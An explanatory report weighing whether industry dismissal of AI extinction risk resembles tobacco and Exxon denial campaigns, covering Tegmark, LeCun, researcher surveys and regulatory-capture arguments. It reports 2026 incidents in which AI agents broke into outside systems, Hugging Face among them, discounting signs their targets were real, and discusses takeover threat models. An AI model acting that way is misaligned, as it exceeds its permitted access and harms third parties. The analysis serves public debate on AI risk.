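# Is industry dismissal of AI extinction risk like tobacco or climate-change denial?

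## What tobacco and oil companies did, and what Tegmark compared to it

Some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently take away their control over their own future. Writers on the subject call this possibility "extinction risk" or "existential risk". These researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Several companies are trying to build it, but nobody has yet. Other researchers think the danger is remote or the idea is confused, and the two sides now argue about each other's motives as well as about computer science.

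Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Since at least 2022 he has compared the AI industry with the tobacco companies, which played down lung cancer for decades, and with the oil companies, which played down climate change. The best-known scientist on the other side is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He and others answer that they disagree honestly about the science. They also say that the companies warning of extinction are the ones that profit from such talk. They mean the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). On this view the labs want regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through rules that smaller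 rivals cannot afford to meet. Such rules could also hurt open models, which LeCun champions and whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The argument was still going in October 2026, when *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputed commentators' claims that the labs' warnings were a scheme to raise their share prices.

If industry doubt about extinction risk resembles the tobacco companies' doubt about cancer, legislators should discount it and not wait for every expert to agree, since such doubt is meant to delay them. If it doesn't, the comparison smears honest scientists and gives legislators an excuse to ignore arguments that may be right. Neither answer settles whether AI will cause extinction, because a company can lie about a danger that turns out to be small, and an honest skeptic can be wrong about a large one.

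### The tobacco companies

In 1939, two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking with lung cancer, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Larger studies followed in 1950. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham described 684 lung cancer patients in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and nearly all the men among them were smokers. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found a similar pattern in London hospitals. In 1953, Wynder's team painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and many of the mice developed cancer. Popular magazines reported the finding, and cigarette sales fell.

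In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They turned to John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, and he persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised smokers in full-page newspaper advertisements that they would cooperate with the public health authorities. The companies then paid for studies designed to contradict the epidemiologists and hired well-known scientists, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*.

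The strategy only required tobacco companies to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were harmful, not to prove them safe, because smokers could then put off quitting and legislators could put off acting. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a now-famous memo that "Doubt is our product" and recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

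Meanwhile the companies' own staff had reached other conclusions. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the cancer literature for the company in early 1953 and wrote that the clinical data tended to confirm the link with heavy smoking. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that nicotine is addictive, yet in 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. Outsiders learned that the companies' private and public statements differed from whistleblowers and from documents the companies had to hand over in court, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their voluntary codes on labelling and marketing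 did not work. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

Tobacco companies also dealt harshly with employees who had damaging information. Philip Morris made its researcher Victor DeNoble withdraw a paper on nicotine addiction in rats in 1983, and closed his laboratory the next year. Brown & Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, after he spoke to a television programme in 1995.

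In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette makers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime. The district court ruled in 2006 that the companies had violated the act and would probably keep violating it. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* records that the appeal court upheld the findings in part, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal in 2010.

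### Exxon

*The Policy Dystopia Model* notes that the fossil fuel industry used the tobacco industry's tactics to cast doubt on global warming. Historians have measured Exxon's private knowledge more exactly than any other company's. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the temperature projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections proved accurate, depending on whether one corrects for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade and were about as accurate as those of academic and government scientists at the time.

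In public the company said something different. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The group included an Exxon lobbyist, and its immediate target was the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gas emissions.

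Exxon was less secretive than the cigarette makers, which matters for the comparison with AI. Its climate scientists published many of their results in ordinary scientific journals. The case against Exxon therefore rests more on the contradiction between its science and its advertisements than on secrecy.

### Five features of a denial campaign

This report uses these two histories to build its own checklist for judging other industries. Other writers on denial divide the subject differently.

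1. There is strong outside evidence of harm, from scientists whom the industry does not pay.
2. The companies have private knowledge that contradicts their public statements.
3. The doubt is paid and organised: companies fund it and coordinate it, where honest skeptics would each reach their own view.
4. The companies and their allies use that doubt against regulation.
5. The companies silence insiders who would tell the public what they know.

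The tobacco companies fit all five features. Exxon fits the first four, but the case that it silenced insiders, the fifth, is much weaker. Private knowledge best distinguishes deceit from error, since a company that sincerely believes its product is safe may be badly wrong without running a campaign of denial. Resistance to regulation is not on the list by itself because almost every industry resists regulation.

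### Baum's forecast

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked in 2018 whether anyone might use doubt about superintelligence in the same way. Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which expresses doubt publicly to achieve something else. The tobacco strategy is one kind of politicized skepticism. To delay regulation, it promotes doubt about the science of a product's harm, and it is aimed at officials and the public much more than at scientists. Baum admitted that the line is not always clear, because someone can make the same statement with both motives. Baum did not take a side on superintelligence itself. He allowed that the skeptics might be right, and that politicized skepticism could do some good if it stopped a harmful regulation.

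At that time Baum found little that resembled the tobacco industry's conduct. Skeptics of superintelligence were not running advertising campaigns, and they mostly did not attack worried scholars. Much of the debate took place in peer-reviewed journals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had done most to publicise the risk, to Donald Trump, but he apologised, which tobacco's defenders seldom did. Baum also cited a survey of 45 projects to build human-level AI, only two of which dismissed the risks.

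Even so, there were hints that some of the skepticism was political. AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises had led to funding cuts, and some had reason to play down grand predictions to protect the field. The psychologist Steven Pinker had attacked the idea of dangerous superintelligence to support a broader story about human progress, using arguments that Baum thought were poorly informed. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also voiced skepticism. Baum thought corporate skepticism was the kind most likely to affect policy, but had no proof of the executives' motives.

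Baum then argued that a campaign of this kind, if one came, could work unusually well, mainly because the experts on the risk are also the people building the technology. Outsiders studied the link between tobacco and cancer, but with superintelligence, Baum wrote, it is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied its effect on the lungs. These experts and their employers have an incentive to avoid restrictions on the technology. Skepticism also has deep roots among computer scientists who take no money from industry. Their independence makes them persuasive, and dishonest people can borrow their honest arguments. The uncertainty is also hard to reduce. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics that can be demonstrated in a laboratory, whereas AI projections rest on complex notions of intelligence, and nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. Finally, some of the companies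 involved own social networks and search engines, a means of shaping public opinion that cigarette makers never had.

Two of these reasons weaken the tobacco comparison, though they also explain why a campaign might succeed. If the experts on AI are largely the people building it, there is less of the outside evidence that made tobacco's denials plainly dishonest. And where uncertainty is real and hard to resolve, a scientist's doubt is poor evidence of bad faith. A skeptic of superintelligence in 2018 had far less evidence to explain away than a scientist who doubted in 1965 that smoking causes cancer.

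Baum also suggested that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. That still seems plausible. If companies do this, their public positions don't reveal their motives, because both alarm and reassurance can serve their interests. Better evidence would come from what they fund, what they lobby for and what their staff say in private.

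### What Tegmark said

Tegmark gave his fullest version of the comparison in a July 2022 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...* (2022). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a machine's goals fit human ones, and Tegmark applied the word to companies. He said that governments are supposed to align companies with the public good, but that Big Tobacco defeated them by regulatory capture, and that Big Oil did the same and spent heavily on manufacturing doubt. He said something similar had already begun in AI, and criticized Big Tech (the largest established technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) for funding academics and lobbying against the European Union's AI Act. He also complained that people kept advising him to talk about safe self-driving cars and drop superintelligence, because it "freaks people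 out".

"I'm not faulting any individuals here," Tegmark told the interviewer, Robert Wiblin. He argued that a tobacco executive who decided to stop selling cigarettes would lose the job, and that someone who thought smoking was terrible would never have got it, so the people at the top sincerely hold the beliefs the company needs them to hold. This is a clever argument, and it weakens the reply that industry skeptics mean what they say, since Tegmark would expect them to. But if sincere and cynical doubt both count as signs of capture, no statement by an industry scientist could count against the theory. The argument also makes the tobacco industry look more sincere than it was, since whoever wrote the 1969 memo knew quite well what he was selling.

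Tegmark, who described himself as an effective altruist, also criticized his own side. He said that some large funders of AI safety made their money in Big Tech, and so may prefer to fund research on making machines obey their owners rather than advocacy for regulating those owners. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk.

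In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an April 2023 essay for TIME magazine, Tegmark (2023) likened superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth and called the most influential responses a mixture of "denial, mockery, and resignation". The title refers to a film satire of climate inaction, so the essay's comparison is with climate denial more than with tobacco. Tegmark listed excuses he had heard from journalists, politicians and researchers, and named Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, for a 2016 quip that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He wrote that most AI researchers get funds from Big Tech directly or indirectly, and that a cynic might quote Upton Sinclair's line about the man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. He then moved away from that view and offered "more innocent explanations", such as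 the difficulty people have in imagining exponential change. He believed the heads of the AI companies had the best intentions, and he commended those who had spoken up.

Soon afterwards the journalist David Sirota interviewed Tegmark for the podcast Lever Time. Sirota asked why AI had no regulator like the one for medicines, and Tegmark cited lobbying and the speed of progress. According to The Lever, he recalled that tobacco companies had resisted regulation too, and added that this was natural and one could not blame companies for defending their interests. He did not name any scientist or mention doubt about science. By the checklist, he claimed almost nothing, because he was describing what any industry does. Sirota used stronger wording in Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023), where he wrote that technology companies were "aping" Big Tobacco. He took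 his evidence from a study that Tegmark had recommended to him, the Grey Hoodie paper on corporate money in universities.

DailyAI reported that Tegmark and LeCun clashed publicly in October 2023, when Tegmark implied that LeCun was not taking existential risk seriously enough. That criticism was about LeCun's judgement as a scientist. No statement has turned up in which Tegmark compares LeCun by name to the tobacco companies or their hired experts.

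Tegmark came closest to the popular form of the comparison in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul that followed one at Bletchley Park in England. He was unhappy that governments had moved on from extinction to a wider idea of safety. Only one of the three high-level groups in Seoul dealt with safety directly, and it covered everything from privacy breaches to catastrophe. In The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024), he said this was just what he had predicted "from industry lobbying". He said the first articles linking smoking with lung cancer came out in 1955, but regulation took until 1980 because of a huge industry push "to distract", and he felt the same was happening now.

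Both dates are wrong. The surgeons' paper appeared in 1939 and the major studies in 1950. (In 2022 Tegmark had placed the first article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*; the best-known American paper of 1950 was in *JAMA*.) The US Surgeon General reported on the hazards of smoking in 1964, Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets from 1966, and cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. Tegmark's larger point about delay still holds. The first federal law came fifteen years after the 1950 studies and was weak, and the Food and Drug Administration gained the power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009.

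The word "distract" is a bigger difficulty, because tobacco companies mostly disputed the evidence, while Tegmark's complaint about Seoul is that the subject had changed. Lobbying could explain that change, as he argues, but ministers may simply have found bias and job losses easier to discuss with voters than extinction. He pointed the newspaper to no document or payment that would show which explanation is right. He did say that many technology chiefs were frightened "at least in private", which sounds like the private knowledge of the tobacco executives. But in the same interview he pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said publicly that AI could mean "lights out" for all of us. Cigarette makers gave no such public warning about their product in 1954, when they set up a research committee to help dispute the evidence.

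No version of the comparison from 2025 has turned up, and by 2026 Tegmark's emphasis had shifted to unregulated products. In an interview early that year, which appears in Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*, he blamed all the leading AI companies for failing to ask the government to turn their voluntary safety promises into binding law. Without regulation, he said, you get thalidomide, tobacco companies "pushing cigarettes on kids", and asbestos. This argument does not depend on anyone having manufactured doubt. The thalidomide case, in which a drug caused severe birth defects around 1960, is mainly about inadequate testing before sale. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he mentioned thalidomide again but not tobacco. He was criticizing AI lobbyists, whose warnings about losing to China he called a "red herring".

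## LeCun's reply: an honest disagreement among scientists

### The quarrel of 2023

In the days before the Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November 2023, several of the best-known people in AI quarrelled on X. Three of them, LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had come to fear that AI might wipe out humanity, but LeCun had not.

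On 29 October Tegmark asked LeCun to "make arguments rather than acronyms". Tegmark also thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for realizing that the case for extinction risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited that case to Hinton, Bengio and other scientists, but also to three company heads: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to DailyAI, LeCun replied the same day that the three executives "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, and said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

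Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made a similar charge in The Australian Financial Review that week. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Hinton answered on 31 October in a post quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He called his resignation from Google in May "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", because he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun said that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key".

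Bengio joined in on 2 November. He said in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun and others were claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows". He thought it dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence that the catastrophe cannot happen. He shared part of LeCun's worry, ranking the concentration of power as the second biggest problem after extinction, and advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

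Nobody in these exchanges mentioned tobacco, and no direct answer from LeCun to the tobacco comparison has turned up since. Tegmark complained of lobbying, and LeCun accused him of the same. LeCun did answer the wider charge of bad faith, and more mildly than his tone suggested. He had joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then explained, as VentureBeat reported, that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". Some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried", he wrote, but they were wrong, they exaggerated, and they had a superiority complex. The denial is a bit strained after the joke. Still, he accepted that some of his opponents were sincere, and he posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about disagreeing and staying friends.

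### LeCun's technical case

Scientists who disagree honestly should give reasons that others can examine, and LeCun has published his for years. Some concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. LeCun says these models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models were trained on, and that most of what the child has learned, such as how objects fall, never appears in text.

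He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model generates an answer. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, the errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from one. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and an answer of 500 tokens, that probability is about 0.7 percent.

The formula is right, but its assumptions are wrong, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, or check its work by running a program. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and an attack like that takes a long chain of steps. The argument about errors has been a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do, though the argument about the physical world has held up better.

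Even if LeCun is right that language models won't lead to human-level AI, he has only shown that the danger is further off. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that LeCun himself thought human-level AI plausible within "a few years to a few decades". LeCun expects it to come from another design, which he is trying to build, so he needs a different argument for his confidence that AI won't cause extinction.

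Part of LeCun's reply rests on a distinction between intelligence and the desire to dominate. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse the two because evolution gave humans both. Humans are social animals, and rank once helped them survive and breed. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and have little use for rank. A machine has no such evolutionary history, so on this view it would want power only if somebody built that desire into it.

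The usual answer comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who has said that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even without an instinct for rank, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and get around obstacles, because these help it reach the goal. This is a good reply to the 2019 essay, but it doesn't show that real machines will pursue such aims very far, and LeCun says designers can forbid them to do so.

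LeCun proposes machines with a world model, a component that predicts how their surroundings will change after each possible action. Such a machine would search for the plan it predicts will best meet its objectives, and its designers would write limits, or guardrails, into that search. A chatbot behaves well because of its training, and a clever user can sometimes prompt it to behave badly. LeCun's machine could not choose a plan that it predicted would break a guardrail, whatever the user typed.

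LeCun expects engineers to refine all this gradually, as they did with jet engines. They could not have made jets safe before jets existed, and making them reliable took decades of building, testing and repair. That is why he dislikes the idea of a "hard take-off", in which a machine becomes superintelligent almost as soon as someone switches it on. In April 2023 he called it a myth and the only reason people were "hyperventilating" about AI risk.

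Guardrails of this kind work only if designers define harm in terms the machine can measure and the world model predicts that harm correctly. If either the definition or the prediction is slightly off, a powerful planner may well find a plan that exploits the error. The jet engine comparison also assumes that people survive the failures and learn from them. LeCun can answer that early machines will be weak and their failures small. The two sides disagree most sharply over whether the mistakes of weak machines will teach engineers enough to control strong ones. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no existing technique that gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. It also acknowledged that its contributors still disagreed about the risks, on questions "minor and major".

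Scientists also disagree about the speed of take-off, and the split does not fit the tobacco comparison. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on 2025 interviews with 25 researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the frontier lab staff. The sample is small, but if industry money were the main source of the doubt, one would expect the reverse.

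### LeCun and the break-ins of 2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now runs AMI Labs in Paris. The company builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). His views on extinction did not change when he left Meta. He told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called Amodei "deluded", which is rude but implies that Amodei is sincere. He also called the warnings of Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 charge that such warnings were a campaign to capture the industry.

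LeCun also had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the companies' sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during a test, which he called leaky and "horribly designed". An OpenAI safety researcher had complained that same week about the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity, so LeCun had support on this point from inside the industry.

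Anthropic had published an assessment of its own incidents in September 2026, and it partly supports LeCun. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet during tests that they had been told were simulations. But Anthropic also judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

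Both explanations can be true. A sound sandbox would have contained the agents, and a more careful agent would have stopped when the evidence suggested that its target was real. LeCun can fairly say that nothing here shows a wish to dominate, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing exactly what it was asked is close to what Russell warned about, on a small scale. The incidents also slightly weaken the hope that steady engineering will make AI safe, since by LeCun's own account some of the richest companies in the field failed to take precautions that would have been enough. They are weak evidence about extinction, because a break-in during a test is very far from killing everyone.

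### What AI researchers believe

The tobacco companies denied what outside scientists had shown to be true. For AI, the closest thing to such evidence is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers about the future of AI, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. It offered payment, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and got answers from 15 percent. It randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions to test whether wording affected the results. One version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential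 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

The median answers to two narrower versions of the question were 5 and 10 percent. All respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

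The figure has hardly moved. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median probability of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome and 20 percent for an extremely good one in the 2016 round. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also gives 5 percent and mentions a similar survey by another team that found 2 percent. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, covers the 2024 round, and its subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

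Critics object mainly to who answers these surveys. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not bothered to open it. Such selection can change the results a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a further complaint, that effective altruism's interest in speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

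AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers part of this well. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was also 5 percent among those who had given the subject little or no thought, so committed worriers did not produce the result. The medians for respondents from industry and from universities were both at least 5 percent. But the views of the 85 percent who did not reply are unknown. About half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, which is only 7 or 8 percent of everyone AI Impacts contacted.

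Other surveys cover slightly different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

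All this shows that worry about extinction is common in the field, but it does not show harm in the way the research on smoking did. Doll and Hill followed some 40,000 British doctors from 1951 and recorded their causes of death. By 1964 the US Surgeon General could report that the average male smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. AI researchers are guessing about an event that has never happened, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think their forecasts highly reliable. The comparison is therefore weak on the first of the five features, strong outside evidence of harm. Unlike an industry scientist who doubted the link with lung cancer in 1964, LeCun is rejecting a widespread but unproven concern rather than a large body of data.

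But the surveys do count against certainty. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says that "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Nothing known about AI supports that number, and Bengio's objection applies to Huang even more than to LeCun. Cigarette makers argued that governments should wait because nobody knew yet, whereas in the AI dispute Bengio is the one citing uncertainty, and he concludes that governments should act.

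### What the skeptics believe in private

The second feature, private knowledge that contradicts public statements, was the most damaging evidence against the tobacco companies. No memo, email or testimony has turned up in which LeCun, Ng, Huang or another prominent skeptic admits believing that AI might well kill everyone. LeCun's record suggests that he believes what he says. He was making much the same arguments in 2019, long before governments took up the subject, and has kept to them since leaving Meta.

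The lack of incriminating documents should not reassure anyone too much, because the tobacco papers took decades to come out and nobody has yet searched the AI companies' files as thoroughly. Still, present evidence does not prove the charge of private knowledge against any of the skeptics.

The best evidence of a gap between private and public statements concerns the companies that warn of extinction risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. If Coxon is right, the heads of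 these labs publicly admit their fear but understate it. That gap is much smaller than the one between tobacco executives' private and public statements.

### Skeptics without an AI company's salary

Many people who doubt extinction risk are not paid by an AI company. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the non-profit Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a public debate against Tegmark and Bengio in Toronto in June 2023. She has argued that a machine more intelligent than us would also understand what people mean, so it would not destroy them by taking an instruction too literally. Her critics reply that a machine may understand what people want and still not be guided by it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in the risk a "quasi-religious ideology" during the 2023 quarrel, and said Big Tech used it to strengthen its own position.

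Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold an AI start-up to Uber in 2016, is the worst fit for the tobacco pattern. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent and that staff at the labs sincerely fear them. But he finds no convincing account of how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would manage to kill every human. He also wants the industry regulated. Tegmark and LeCun clashed again in November 2023, as the European Union was settling its AI Act. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus sided with LeCun on whether language models understand anything and with Tegmark on regulation, and declared Tegmark the overall winner.

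Such people show that one can reach LeCun's conclusion without being paid to, but others who hold it may still have a financial interest in it, as LeCun does. AMI Labs sells an alternative to language models, so he gains if customers think those models are a dead end, and he would lose if governments restricted AI research out of fear.

A stake like that is a reason to check an argument, as statisticians did in the debate over tobacco. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. In the 1950s he suggested that some gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. This could have been true even though he was paid. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues tested the suggestion by calculating how common such a gene would have to be. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of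 non-smokers, a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found anything like it.

Anyone can check LeCun's formula for errors, whoever pays him, and it doesn't hold up very well. But his "zero concerns" is a judgement that outsiders cannot check, so they have more reason to ask what he stands to gain from it. They should ask the same about Altman and Amodei, whose estimates of the danger are also judgements and whose companies have far more money at stake than his.

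## The opposite charge: that warnings of extinction serve the industry

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed it, publicly warning that the technology they build might kill everyone. This weakens the tobacco comparison, because no tobacco chief executive gave a comparable warning about cigarettes.

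Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed too, as did more than 100 professors of AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the few senior people from Big Tech to sign. His chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, and neither did Zuckerberg, Huang, LeCun or Ng.

A company can still gain from a warning about its own product, as Baum pointed out in 2018. Critics have suggested that AI companies' warnings could bring in rules that hurt rivals, draw attention away from harms AI already causes, or advertise how powerful the product is. People often treat these as one argument, but they work differently, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

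### Regulatory capture

In 2023 Ng objected to licensing. If fear of extinction leads a government to require a licence before training a powerful model, every developer has to pay for lawyers, tests and audits, and much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the firm. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, and half at a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Developers of open models face a further problem, because they cannot withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded if a regulator objects.

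Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known version of this charge in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed the legal shops. Andreessen argues that the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear it, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open models.

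The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October 2026 that such stories are "clearly false", arguing first that experts outside the companies worry as much as those inside. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is a good reply to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't rebut Andreessen, whose theory assumes that many people outside the companies are sincere believers, or "Baptists".

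Alexander's evidence about the executives is more useful, because they are the supposed bootleggers. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of it. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Neither man had an AI company to protect, so their fear was very probably real. But a sincere belief can still become commercially useful once the believer runs an AI company, and he may choose which rules to ask for, and when, to suit that company.

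The journalist Garrison Lovely replied differently in December 2024. He argued that if talk of extinction served the industry, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be its strongest promoters, but most of them dismiss it. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Huang told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Lovely found only one current head of such a company, Elon Musk, who had explicitly warned of extinction.

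Lovely also retold a story from *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the field. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with some of Facebook's researchers, including LeCun, hoping that Musk would tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Tobacco executives had a similar motive. The story does not suggest that Zuckerberg privately thought Musk was right, so it falls well short of the tobacco industry's deceit. But it supports Tegmark's suspicion that some people in the industry wanted less talk of extinction for political reasons.

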